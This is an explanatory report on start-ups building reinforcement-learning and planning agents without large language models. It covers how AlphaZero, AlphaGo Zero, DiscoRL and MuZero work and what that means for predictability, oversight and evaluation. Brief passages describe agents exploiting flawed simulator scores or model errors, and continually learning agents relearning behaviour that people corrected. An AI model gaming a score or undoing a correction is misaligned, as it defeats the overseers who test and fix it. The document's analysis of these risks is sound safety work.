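# AI companies that build agents on reinforcement learning and planning instead of large language models: designs and safety

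## What these companies build, and how it differs from a large language model

An agent-first system is an AI system built around choosing actions, through learned experience or planning, with no large language model at its core. A large language model (LLM) is a network that developers first train to predict human text and then adapt to follow instructions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Agent-first systems became famous before LLMs did. Google's London laboratory DeepMind built AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and then built programs that outplayed the best humans at chess, shogi and StarCraft II. After chatbots arrived, most of the money and attention went to text-based systems.

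By June 2026 two start-ups, Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs, had each raised more than a billion dollars to build AI on foundations other than large language models. In July Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding the modern study of learning by trial and error, opened another, Oak Lab. None of them sells a product yet, and they have published little about what they are building, so most of the evidence on how such systems behave comes from forerunners: AlphaZero and MuZero, DeepMind's later game-playing systems; Dreamer, a line of agents that practise inside a simulation they have learned; and V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta that learns from video and can plan robot movements. Results from these forerunners are better evidence about a family of designs than about whatever the companies eventually release.

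### The agent loop

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to increase its total reward, where the reward is a single number that scores each step. For example, a controller for the heating in one room receives an observation (the temperature) every ten minutes and picks an action (heater on or off). At the end of the step it receives a reward, and the cycle repeats. The chip maker NVIDIA, which is designing computing infrastructure with Ineffable, describes the same cycle at industrial scale, where the system has to act, observe, score and update without pause.

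Someone has to define the reward. Suppose an engineer subtracts one point for each degree the room is above or below 20°C at the end of a step, and three points for each step the heater runs. The room starts at 18°C, warms by one degree per step when the heater is on, and cools by one degree per step when it is off.

An agent trained only on the next reward would leave the heater off. Heating brings the room to 19°C and scores −1 − 3 = −4, while doing nothing lets it fall to 17°C and scores −3. On a cold evening that is a bad habit. The standard remedy is to train on the discounted return, a weighted sum of all the rewards still to come:

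G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks, and it sets how much later rewards count. Take γ = 0.9 and the plan "on, on, off". The room goes to 19, 20 and back to 19°C, and the rewards are −4, −3 and −1. Over three steps

G = −4 + 0.9 × (−3) + 0.81 × (−1) = −7.51.

Leaving the heater off throughout gives rewards of −3, −4 and −5, so G = −3 − 3.6 − 4.05 = −10.65. Heating has the higher return, although its first reward is lower. If the designer lowers γ below about 0.39, leaving the heater off has the higher return and the room goes cold. The program contains no explicit instruction to keep people warm or let them freeze, and the behaviour follows from two penalties and the constant γ.

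The remaining parts of an agent help it get a high return. The policy is the rule, usually a network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. For the room, the policy might be to turn the heater on below 20°C. The value function is a learned estimate of how much future reward a situation will lead to. It would give a room at 19°C a higher value than a room at 15°C, which is useful because the evening continues after the three steps. The world model is a learned predictor of what will happen after a given action. Here it would predict that the room warms by one degree with the heater on and cools by one degree with it off. An agent with a world model can also search by comparing possible sequences of actions before choosing one. There are eight on-off sequences of three steps, and "on, on, off" has the highest return.

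An agent can do without some of these parts; for example, a policy alone can run a heater. The idea of a world model is much older than the current companies. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a small model of reality and of its own possible actions, and so can try out alternatives before anything happens. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains that the phrase has become a label for whatever current AI lacks, which is a good reason to keep the narrow definition.

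In a board game, an agent can plan with the rules as its model, but a factory or a street has no rulebook, so the agent has to learn a model. In the venture firm Sequoia's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton claimed that the field has no instance of an agent learning a model and then planning with it. Javed, his co-founder, immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovers for itself. MuZero is a counterexample to the broader claim, since it learned a model of its games without being given the rules and then searched with it.

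### Text first, reward second

LLMs are usually trained in two stages, as Kahn (2026) describes in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. In pretraining, the network learns from vast amounts of text which words are likely to follow which. Post-training then adds some RL. Human evaluators rate the model's outputs, sometimes with only a thumbs up or down, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. Developers now also use rewards that a program can compute, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

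The terms used for the heating controller also apply to this later stage. The observation is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the LLM itself. This generality is part of RL's appeal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a position paper, argues that RL could provide the whole framework for the scientific study of intelligent agents. The same generality means that using RL does not distinguish these companies from the leading labs, which all apply RL to their LLMs.

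The designs differ in where RL starts. When it starts from an LLM, the policy already produces fluent prose and reproduces much of how people go about a task, and RL adjusts that behavior. An agent that learns by RL alone typically begins with random settings. The heating controller would spend its first days switching on and off at random, and it would learn only from the reward and how the room responded. One way to classify a doubtful case is to imagine removing the text-prediction stage. RL would then have almost nothing to reinforce in an LLM, because random strings of characters practically never earn a reward. AlphaZero would be unaffected, because it never had such a stage.

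Pretraining uses a fixed set of human data, as NVIDIA points out, whereas RL generates its data during training. Developers can therefore search a pretraining dataset beforehand for material they want to exclude. With RL, they can inspect the environment and the reward beforehand, but not the agent's experience, because it doesn't exist until the agent acts.

David Silver, the founder of Ineffable, argues for giving up text because LLMs, though powerful, stay within the limits of human knowledge. The usual example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which expert commentators took for a mistake but which turned out to be a key to winning. Kahn observes that human raters might have given such a move a thumbs down. This is a fair objection to training on human ratings, but it applies much less to an LLM that learns from computed rewards, since a proof checker accepts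 a strange-looking proof as readily as a familiar one. A weaker objection still applies to such an LLM, because pretraining on text shapes what it tries.

### Who is building them

Silver played a central part in AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, and left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a company registered two months earlier. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed round, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investment programme, announced that it would invest alongside the British Business Bank and that it gives the companies it backs access to the country's largest AI supercomputers.

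*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Sequoia partners Huang and Lin, gives the plainest account of Ineffable's design. It describes an agent that learns only from the consequences of its own actions, with "No pre-training. No imitation." This is a statement of intent from investors with a financial stake in the outcome, as Sequoia co-led the funding round. *On a mission to make first contact with superintelligence*, an essay by another investor, EQT Ventures, offers evolution as a precedent because it produced minds with no earlier intelligence to copy. Evolution took billions of years, so the precedent shows that this approach is possible but doesn't settle whether anyone can afford it.

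Ineffable has shown no system. In June, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had a computing supplier but no product. In September, Silver brought in six "cofounders", four of them former DeepMind colleagues. One of the six, Junhyuk Oh, who was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new RL algorithms, will run the RL work. Kahn infers that Ineffable will automate some of its own research. If that is right, people may write neither the policy nor the procedure that trains it.

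Keen Technologies is older and smaller. John Carmack, known for video games such as Doom, founded it in 2022 with an initial funding round of $20 million. Amii, the Alberta institute where Sutton is chief scientific adviser, later announced that Sutton would work with Carmack towards a prototype of general AI by 2030. At a conference in 2025, Carmack showed an agent learning Atari games on a physical console, using a camera and a motorised joystick.

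Sutton and Javed left Keen in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. They still share Carmack's belief in RL. But in a statement reproduced in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and asks for new ideas rather than more tweaks. Their goal is an agent with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current technology, but hopes it will be possible in five to ten years. So far Oak Lab has published a research post, summarised in The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. It describes a learning algorithm named NetworkIDBD that, in the founders' own tests, picks the predictable part out of a noisy stream of data where the standard method absorbs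 the noise.

Ineffable and Oak Lab disagree on basic questions, although Silver was once Sutton's student. Ineffable wants to use no human data. Sutton thinks that prior knowledge and new learning "should be friends", and Javed accepts pretraining as long as the system keeps learning afterwards. Javed even says that Oak Lab's algorithms could train a new foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose network that LLMs are. The two companies also differ on simulation. Ineffable and NVIDIA are preparing for models that learn through simulation and experience, while Sutton thinks any simulator that people write is far too small for the world it represents. Javed would let agents learn from simulators, but only if the agents build them.

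Phaidra is the one of these companies with agents in industrial use. Jim Gao, who had worked on machine learning for cooling Google's data centres, founded it in 2019 with Vedavyas Panneershelvam and Katie Hoffman. Its agents control cooling equipment, a task similar to the heating controller's but with more valves to adjust.

| Company | Founders and date | Reported funding | Where the knowledge comes from | Shown in public |
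|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver; registered November 2025 | $1.1 billion | The agent's own trial and error | No system yet |
| Oak Lab | Richard Sutton, Khurram Javed; July 2026 | No figure published | A continuous stream of experience | One research post with an algorithm |
| Keen Technologies | John Carmack; 2022 | $20 million first round | Experience over time | Atari games on physical hardware |
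| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun; after leaving Meta in late 2025 | $1.03 billion | Watching the world, then planning | Research; no product |
| Phaidra | Jim Gao, Vedavyas Panneershelvam, Katie Hoffman; 2019 | Venture capital | Operating data from the plant | Agents that control cooling equipment |

### Where the line runs

AMI Labs is a borderline case because its founder, Yann LeCun, favours planning over RL. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) recounts that he left to build systems that learn about the physical world the way a child or an animal does. LeCun holds that a system that cannot foresee the results of its actions hardly counts as an agent. This foresight is supposed to come from a world model that learns mostly by watching. In lectures, he has for years advised researchers to abandon RL in favour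 of planning with a learned model, except when a plan turns out differently from what the model predicted.

AMI's intended design uses a world model and search, with little of the reward-driven trial and error that defines Ineffable. It still belongs in this group because it chooses actions and has no LLM at its core. The difference matters for safety because engineers can, at least in principle, write down a planner's objective and change it between plans, whereas the objective of an agent trained by RL is embedded in its network as learned behavior.

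It is hard to judge how close AMI is to such a system. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's own circle in May showed that current models are brittle. In September, AMI's vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, described the company as in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Begeek's *World models* (2026) notes that even partners and suppliers of such firms sometimes do not know exactly what the firms are working on.

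A company that builds world models counts as agent-first only if its models end up choosing actions. World Labs, started by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, has a platform called Marble that generates explorable environments, where people or other companies' agents may then act. Overworld, whose founder left LLM research after eight years, wants AI that can understand and navigate a world, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

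Companies that tune LLMs with RL fall outside this category, even if they describe their work in language like Silver's. So do companies that supply training environments. Alterra Labs builds environments in which AI developers can improve their models' clinical judgment (Shao, 2026, *Alterra Labs announces $12.5 million seed round*), and Plato builds simulated workplaces for AI agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Such environments can train an LLM or another kind of system, so using one doesn't show how the agent is designed. Learning after release doesn't show this either. Javed counts the autocomplete model of Cursor, a programming tool, as an example of continual learning because its developers keep updating it from users' data, but it is still a language model.

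This report draws the line here because much current safety work on LLMs relies on what they learn from text pretraining. Testers can question the model in plain words and can often read its chain of thought, the written reasoning an LLM produces before it answers or acts. Its behaviour also starts from imitation of people, which gives some idea of what to expect, though RL can make it less humanlike. An agent that has never learned from text offers none of this by default, so its designers have to find substitutes. Some systems combine the two approaches. AlphaProof, which investors list among Silver's achievements, joined AlphaZero's method to a language model that had already learned from text, so its results are weak evidence about agents without such a model.

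### Predictability, oversight and evaluation

Three properties decide how far people can rely on any of these systems.

Predictability is how accurately people can say in advance what a system will do, especially in situations that its training did not include. For example, if the heating controller has trained through one winter and somebody opens a window in April, people may not know whether it will keep heating while the warm air escapes. Predicting each action is harder than predicting the result. Chess players describe AlphaZero's style as alien and cannot say what it will play next, but they are very confident that it will beat them. Predicting the result is enough for a game, but a machine in a hospital or a power station can do damage through the actions it takes to reach the result.

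Oversight is people's ability to see what a system is doing or about to do, and to stop or correct it in time. Someone can stop the heating controller by unplugging it without knowing why it switched on. A controller that searches could display its planned actions, such as "on, on, off", before it acts, while one with only a policy displays just the next action, "on". Correcting an agent takes more than unplugging it, because the change has to last. If the agent keeps learning from the old reward, it may well relearn the behaviour that somebody has just fixed.

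Evaluation concerns whether people can find out, by testing a system before use, how it will behave when it matters. The test has to resemble real use closely enough for the results to apply there. To test how an LLM responds to a burst pipe, a tester can describe one in a sentence, but testing the heating controller requires simulating a burst pipe or causing a real one. The tested system also has to be the same as the one people will use. This is easy to ensure for a network whose weights stay fixed after release, but the agent Oak Lab has in mind never stops learning, so it would start to differ from the tested version on its first day of use.

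## Learning without human data through self-play and simulation

Ineffable Intelligence wants to build an agent that Silver calls a superlearner. Huang and Lin say it will learn everything from elementary motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs "in a world built to teach it". It should rediscover language, science and mathematics along the way, and then go beyond them. The company has not published a description of that world or of the reward the agent will receive there. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that the company will use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips through Google Cloud.

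A large order for computing power is consistent with this method, because an agent that starts with no data has to generate all of it. AlphaZero, which Silver's team at DeepMind built in 2017, is the best-documented example of the method. Ineffable has published nothing that shows how much of this earlier design it will keep.

### How AlphaZero learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search procedure. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go but no human games, and learned by self-play, training against copies of itself.

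The network takes a board position and returns a policy P, which gives a probability for each move, and a value v. The value estimates how the game will end for the player to move, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. The network's parameters start out random, so both outputs are uninformative at first.

The search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. On each pass, the program follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. The program then adds the resulting value, v, to the running average for every move on the path, flipping the sign for the opponent's moves. After many passes, a move's average reflects positions several moves ahead, so the program usually plays better with the search than with the network alone.

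On the way down, the program has to divide its attention between moves that look good and moves it has barely examined. It follows the move with the highest score on this rule:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found after that move, P is the probability the network gives the move, and n is the number of times the search has visited it. N is the total number of visits to all moves available in that position, and c is a constant that sets how much exploration counts.

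Suppose there are two legal moves and c = 1.5. Move A has a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.95 and 80 visits. Move B has a Q of 0.48, a P of 0.05 and 2 visits. N is therefore 82, and the scores are

A: 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.95 × √82 / 81 ≈ 0.66

B: 0.48 + 1.5 × 0.05 × √82 / 3 ≈ 0.71

The next pass goes to B, although the network assigned it a probability of only 5%. If B's average stays at 0.48, its score falls to about 0.65 and the search goes back to A. If the pass reaches a won position worth +1, B's average jumps to about 0.65 and its score to about 0.82, so the search keeps returning to B. The program can therefore play a move that its network rated as unlikely, which means the network's probabilities alone don't always predict its play.

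When the search stops, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, π. If A received 30 visits out of 100 and B received 70, π is 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. The program picks a move using π, then does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends and the rules give the result, z. Every position in the game now comes with two training targets: the search's probabilities π and the actual result z. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

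l = (z − v)² − π · log p + λ‖θ‖²

where p is the network's list of move probabilities. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. If v was 0.5 and the player went on to win, it is 0.25, and if the player lost, it is 2.25. The second term penalises the network for disagreeing with the search. In the example, where the network had put 0.95 on A and 0.05 on B, it comes to about 2.11, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.61 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. The last term, with a small constant λ, discourages very large parameters.

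The retrained network makes the next searches stronger, and the games they produce supply better training targets. AlphaZero's training could otherwise drift into error by reinforcing the network's own estimates, but z comes from the rules of the game and is independent of them. Near the end of a game, the search reaches checkmates, so the network can learn to judge those positions first, and later searches can use those judgments to evaluate earlier positions. Self-play also keeps the opponent at the right level. A beginner would lose every game against a grandmaster, but two beginners playing at random will still produce some wins and losses to learn from.

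Silver and colleagues used 5,000 chips to generate games and 64 to train AlphaZero's network, which suggests that generating games took most of the computation. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, a champion shogi program, after less than two. In matches of 100 games, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo with 90 wins, two draws and eight losses. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search towards promising moves. The programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the matches compare whole systems and can't isolate the contribution of self-play.

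*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. DeepMind used the same method for each game but trained a separate copy, so the copy that plays chess can't play shogi. A superlearner would have to carry what it learned in one domain into the next, which AlphaZero never had to do.

AlphaZero learned without examples of good human play, but people still supplied the rules, the encoding of the board, the scoring, the search procedure and the loss function. It found the twelve most popular human chess openings on its own and played each of them frequently during training. An agent may therefore arrive at a good deal of human knowledge without copying it when the problem is as tightly defined as chess. That gives some hope that such agents won't be alien in every respect, though chess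 players chose those openings because they work, which isn't the reason for every human habit.

### What AlphaGo Zero gained by leaving out human games

AlphaZero grew out of AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by studying thousands of human games, so the series allows a rare comparison between training with and without them. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's own account of the *Nature* paper, Silver and Hassabis (2017) give approximate Elo ratings, which measure players' relative strength.

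| Program | Began with human games | Approximate Elo rating | Hardware for play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,100 | 176 graphics chips |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,700 | 48 of Google's AI chips |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,800 | 4 of Google's AI chips |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Over 5,000 | 4 of Google's AI chips |

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. After 40 days and millions of games against itself, it was also stronger than AlphaGo Master.

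Huang and Lin give too much credit to the removal of human data when they attribute to it the whole rise from AlphaGo Lee's rating of about 3,700 to AlphaGo Zero's of over 5,000. Master, which had also started from human games, was already at about 4,800. That left AlphaGo Zero with a lead of roughly 200 points over Master, enough to win about three games in four, whereas a lead of 1,300 points means winning practically every game. DeepMind also made several other changes between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. It merged two networks into one, dropped the hand-made features that had described the board to earlier versions, and stopped using fast random games to judge positions. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, Silver said that algorithms had mattered much more than data or computing power.

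The comparison shows that human examples were unnecessary in Go, and that a program trained without them could overtake the best program that had used them. It is much weaker evidence that human examples had held the earlier programs back.

AlphaZero dropped a test used in training AlphaGo Zero, a change that matters more for safety than for playing strength. In AlphaGo Zero's training, a new network took over generating games only if it beat the current best one by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero instead updated a single network continually. The test measured only playing strength, but it created a series of fixed versions, and engineers could in principle have added other tests at the same point. Continual updating has no such natural pause, so developers who want one have to add it.

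### Learning the learning rule

People wrote AlphaZero's loss function, which determines how experience changes the network. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) used another network to determine those changes. Silver was the paper's last author, and its first author, Junhyuk Oh, is now at Ineffable.

The DiscoRL system has two nested loops. In the inner loop, agents play games and learn. A second network, called the teacher in the follow-up experiment *GREMLIN* (2026), reads each agent's actions, rewards and predictions. It then outputs the action probabilities the agent should have had and the predictions it should have made, and the agent's network moves towards these targets. In the outer loop, a program measures how much reward the agents collect after learning this way and adjusts the teacher so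 that the next agents will collect more. The result is a learning rule that can train a new agent in a game the teacher has never encountered.

Disco57, the rule developed by training on 57 Atari games, scored 13.86 on that benchmark and beat earlier human-designed rules, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is an average over the middle half of the games, on a scale where 1 is the level of a human tester. Because the rule was developed on those games, its results elsewhere are more informative. It also worked on ProcGen, where a program generates new levels, on Crafter, a survival game, and on NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game. A later version, Disco103, drew on 103 games and did better still. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that it matched or surpassed a standard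 type of human-designed rule on Atari, ProcGen and Crafter.

The learned rule makes agents harder to oversee. In AlphaZero, the term (z − v)² trains v to forecast the game's result, so an engineer can check v against what happens. In DiscoRL, some of the quantities that the agent learns to predict have no meaning fixed in advance, because the rule was shaped by whatever helped agents earn reward. An engineer who wants to know what one of them represents has to investigate it like any other part of the network. A fault in the rule could also spread to every agent that learns from it. However, DeepMind released Disco103 with its code, so outsiders can train agents with it and look for such faults, which they can't do with most companies' training methods.

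The rule still depended on people because they had designed all 103 games. *GREMLIN* tested whether a program could supply the games as well. It trained a teacher on sixteen small worlds whose workings came from randomly set neural networks. The trained teacher beat an untrained one on all 26 test games, but DQN, a hand-designed method that DeepMind developed for Atari a decade ago, outscored it on most of them. Sixteen worlds is a small number, and longer training might close the gap. For now, the strong results come from games that people made for other people to enjoy. Those games reflect human ideas about what makes an interesting challenge, so an agent "with no human data" could still inherit a lot from the people who design its world.

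### What a game supplies and the world does not

AlphaZero's loop relies on three features of board games. The rules are exact, so the search can compute the position that follows each move. Games are quick to reset and losing does no harm, so the program can play millions of them. The score is clear, so every game has an undisputed result. If any of these is missing, the loop needs a substitute. Without exact rules, the search plans with inaccurate predictions of where moves lead. Without quick, harmless resets, the program can't generate enough data, and without a clear score, the network has no reliable outcome z to learn from.

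Even in games, self-play has sometimes needed human data. Of the four precedents in Silver's lineage that Huang and Lin name, only AlphaZero learned without it. The original AlphaGo used human data, and so did AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. StarCraft II hides much of the map and offers an enormous number of possible actions, and AlphaStar imitated recorded human games before it played against versions of itself. AlphaProof used human data because it started from a language model.

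Some scientific problems resemble games closely enough to try learning through simulation. Silver and Hassabis suggested protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials as fields that a computer can simulate well, and Smithsonian Magazine's report added drug composition and particle physics. For example, an agent could search for a molecule that blocks a certain protein. The simulator computes how the molecule binds, a reset takes no time, and the binding strength serves as a score. But exact quantum calculations are too slow for millions of trials, so the simulator has to approximate, and the agent may find molecules that score well only because the approximation is wrong. The score also measures only binding, so a molecule could score well and still be useless as a drug because it poisons the liver.

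When people write a simulator, they put the laws of physics they know into it, so an agent that works out those laws has only rediscovered them. This limits what simulation could teach the machine that Huang and Lin imagine, which would derive the laws of physics from first principles. The machine could still find unnoticed consequences of the known laws, which is a large part of chemistry and engineering. To find an unknown law, it would need measurements from the actual world, where experiments take time, cost money and can't be reset. Ineffable may intend to connect its agent to real instruments at some stage, but this would change the economics of the method, because 5,000 chips can play chess all night, while laboratory experiments have to wait for cells to grow.

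Economics is harder to simulate because the rules of an economy are largely the behaviour of people. A designer could write that behaviour from theory, but the agent would then learn the theory. The designer could instead fit it to records of what people have done, but this would use human data indirectly. A third option, the closest to self-play, is to fill the simulation with learning agents and let an economy emerge among them. Ineffable has relevant experience. Kahn reports that its head of science, Wojciech Czarnecki, worked at DeepMind on agents that had to cooperate or compete in teams.

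Simulated societies are difficult because every agent's surroundings change as the others learn. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* treats as an open question what happens when a learned rule such as Disco103, which comes from settings with a single learner, has to work alongside a partner that is also adapting. In a two-player game with one winner, an agent that improves against itself generally becomes a better player overall, but agents in a cooperative setting can settle on conventions that work only within their group. Agents that invented their own currency, contracts or language might be very competent in their own world but baffling to people. Someone also still has to decide what counts as a good economy, which is a political question that can't be answered by simulation.

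Sutton's objection that hand-written simulators are too small to capture the world applies to all of these schemes. In their conversation with Sequoia, Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that no agent can capture the whole world either, so it needs to update its approximations for as long as it operates. If they are right, an agent can start learning in a simulated world but has to continue learning outside it.

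Simulated worlds have a safety advantage because their designers can decide what the agent encounters, log everything it does and rerun the same situation, none of which is possible with an agent operating in a city. An agent trained only on simulated molecules also has no knowledge of people, computer networks or its own developers that it could misuse. But this protection shrinks as the agent becomes more useful. An agent that advises on economic policy, for example, needs a good deal of information about people, which its designers have to provide.

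### Does human data limit discovery?

The expense of building such worlds would make sense if human data were holding AI back. Index Ventures, another of Ineffable's investors, gives the most sweeping version of the company's thesis in *The Superlearner*, which claims that human knowledge itself limits intelligence. Silver and Sutton made the general case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, they want agents that learn from their own experience over months or years and use world models to predict the results of their actions. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes this as a shift away from learning solely from human data. Silver and Sutton also propose a different source of rewards, which affects how designers specify what an agent should do.

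The argument for the thesis is that training a network to predict human text rewards it for writing what people would have written. Human text doesn't contain what nobody knows yet, so this training doesn't particularly reward the network for discovering it. The network may combine familiar ideas in new ways, but the training gives it no signal about which combinations are good.

Sutton developed this last point in a June 2026 speech, reported in The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. On Sutton's account, discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. Evolution, the scientific method, search and RL all work this way. A purely generative model produces variations but doesn't evaluate them, so any new and valuable idea it produces goes unrecognised and is lost. The evaluation can come from a person or from a clear test,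 such as whether a game ends in checkmate, a proof is valid or a program runs.

This is a good argument, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Ineffable needs. Sutton criticizes models that never evaluate their own output. He considers AlphaGo, AlphaFold and Claude Code, among other systems, capable of true discovery. AlphaGo began with human games, AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from ones that scientists had already worked out, and Claude Code is a programming tool built on an LLM. All three learned from human data and then had some means of checking their work. By Sutton's own list, then, a system can learn from human data and still make discoveries, and evaluation is what matters.

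Mathematics in 2026 provides a much bigger test. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) concludes that frontier AI systems have become superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, and reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of these problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of them all, while working with internal Claude models. According to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), Alpöge published a formal proof the same day, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

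OpenAI's results show the same thing on a larger scale. In October the company released work on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000 each. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which are well suited to brute search.

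These results are discoveries, and they come from systems whose training began with human text, so starting from human knowledge does not necessarily limit a system to it. The results do not refute Sutton, though, because the systems did much more than imitate text. Their developers train them with RL after pretraining, and proof checking can separate a valid argument from a merely plausible one. In Sutton's terms, text supplied a rich source of variation and the checker supplied evaluation. People, including Alpöge, also helped.

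One reaction in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) shows how much human-written text contributed. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. He found the trick, and papers that had used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative". An agent with no human data would have had to invent both fields and then the trick that connects them.

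An agent learning mathematics without human data would have trouble getting started. Proof checking provides a clear score, exact rules and easy resets, as games do, but mathematics has no opponent. Two Go players moving at random always produce a winner, but a program that writes random symbols will almost never prove anything, so the checker would reject nearly everything and the agent would learn next to nothing. The agent could perhaps set itself very easy problems and work upwards, and one half of it might even compete with the other by setting problems that are just too hard. No company has shown that this approach can reach research mathematics starting without human data.

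Silver's supporters reply that mathematicians had built up centuries of techniques and a long list of unsolved problems, and that LLM-based systems may be solving the ones those techniques can solve. Once those run out, progress might depend on concepts that no human has come up with, and a system trained on human mathematics could be at a disadvantage. Go offers a little support for this, since AlphaGo Zero ended up stronger than Master and found moves that human players had overlooked. But the difference between the two was modest, and Go has no literature of proofs to build on. There is also no sign yet that AI results in mathematics are starting to run out.

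The case for learning from experience is much stronger than the case for giving up human data, and Ineffable tends to conflate the two. An LLM-based agent can also run experiments and programs and learn from the results. Training without human text removes a possible source of bias, but also the written reasoning and familiarity with human concepts that people now use to oversee LLM-based agents. So far, there is no sign that giving these up is necessary, at least in mathematics. The case for doing so would be stronger if an agent trained without human data solved a problem that LLM-based systems could not, which is an obvious experiment for a company with Ineffable's computing budget.

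## Planning with a learned model of the world

AlphaZero used the rules of chess to work out where each move would lead. Outside board games, a planning agent needs a learned world model to predict the results of its actions. This allows a new kind of failure, in which the planner chooses an action only because the model wrongly predicts a good result.

### Plan, act, plan again

Robots and industrial controllers that plan usually do so over a short window of H steps. For each candidate sequence of actions a₁, ..., a_H, the world model predicts the situations ŝ₁, ..., ŝ_H that would follow, where the hat marks a prediction. A cost function c turns each predicted situation and action into a number. Costs are rewards with the sign reversed, so the planner looks for the sequence with the lowest total

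J = c(ŝ₁, a₁) + c(ŝ₂, a₂) + ... + c(ŝ_H, a_H).

The agent carries out only the first action, or the first few, then observes the result and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control, and they were already applying it to industrial processes in the 1970s.

In the room heater example, the room is again at 18°C, and the earlier penalties are counted as costs. When the controller plans three steps ahead, "on, on, off" is still the best plan, with a total cost of 8, so it switches the heater on for one step. If somebody has opened a window and the room is still at 18°C ten minutes later, the next plan starts from 18°C instead of the 19°C the model predicted, so the prediction error doesn't carry over.

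The controller's behavior depends heavily on the length of the window. With H = 1 the heater stays off, as it did for the agent trained only on the next reward. Replanning doesn't help, because in a room below 20°C, heating for a single step always has a cost one point higher than leaving the heater off, so the room keeps getting colder. With H = 2 the controller heats the room. Another solution is to keep the window short and add a learned estimate of all the costs after it, which is a value function with the sign reversed.

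### MuZero: searching a learned game

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced AlphaZero's rules with three networks that they trained together:

s⁰ = h(observations)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation network h turns recent observations into a hidden state s⁰, which is a long list of numbers. In chess the observations are the last 100 board positions, and in an Atari game the last 32 screen images and actions. The dynamics network g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction network f takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

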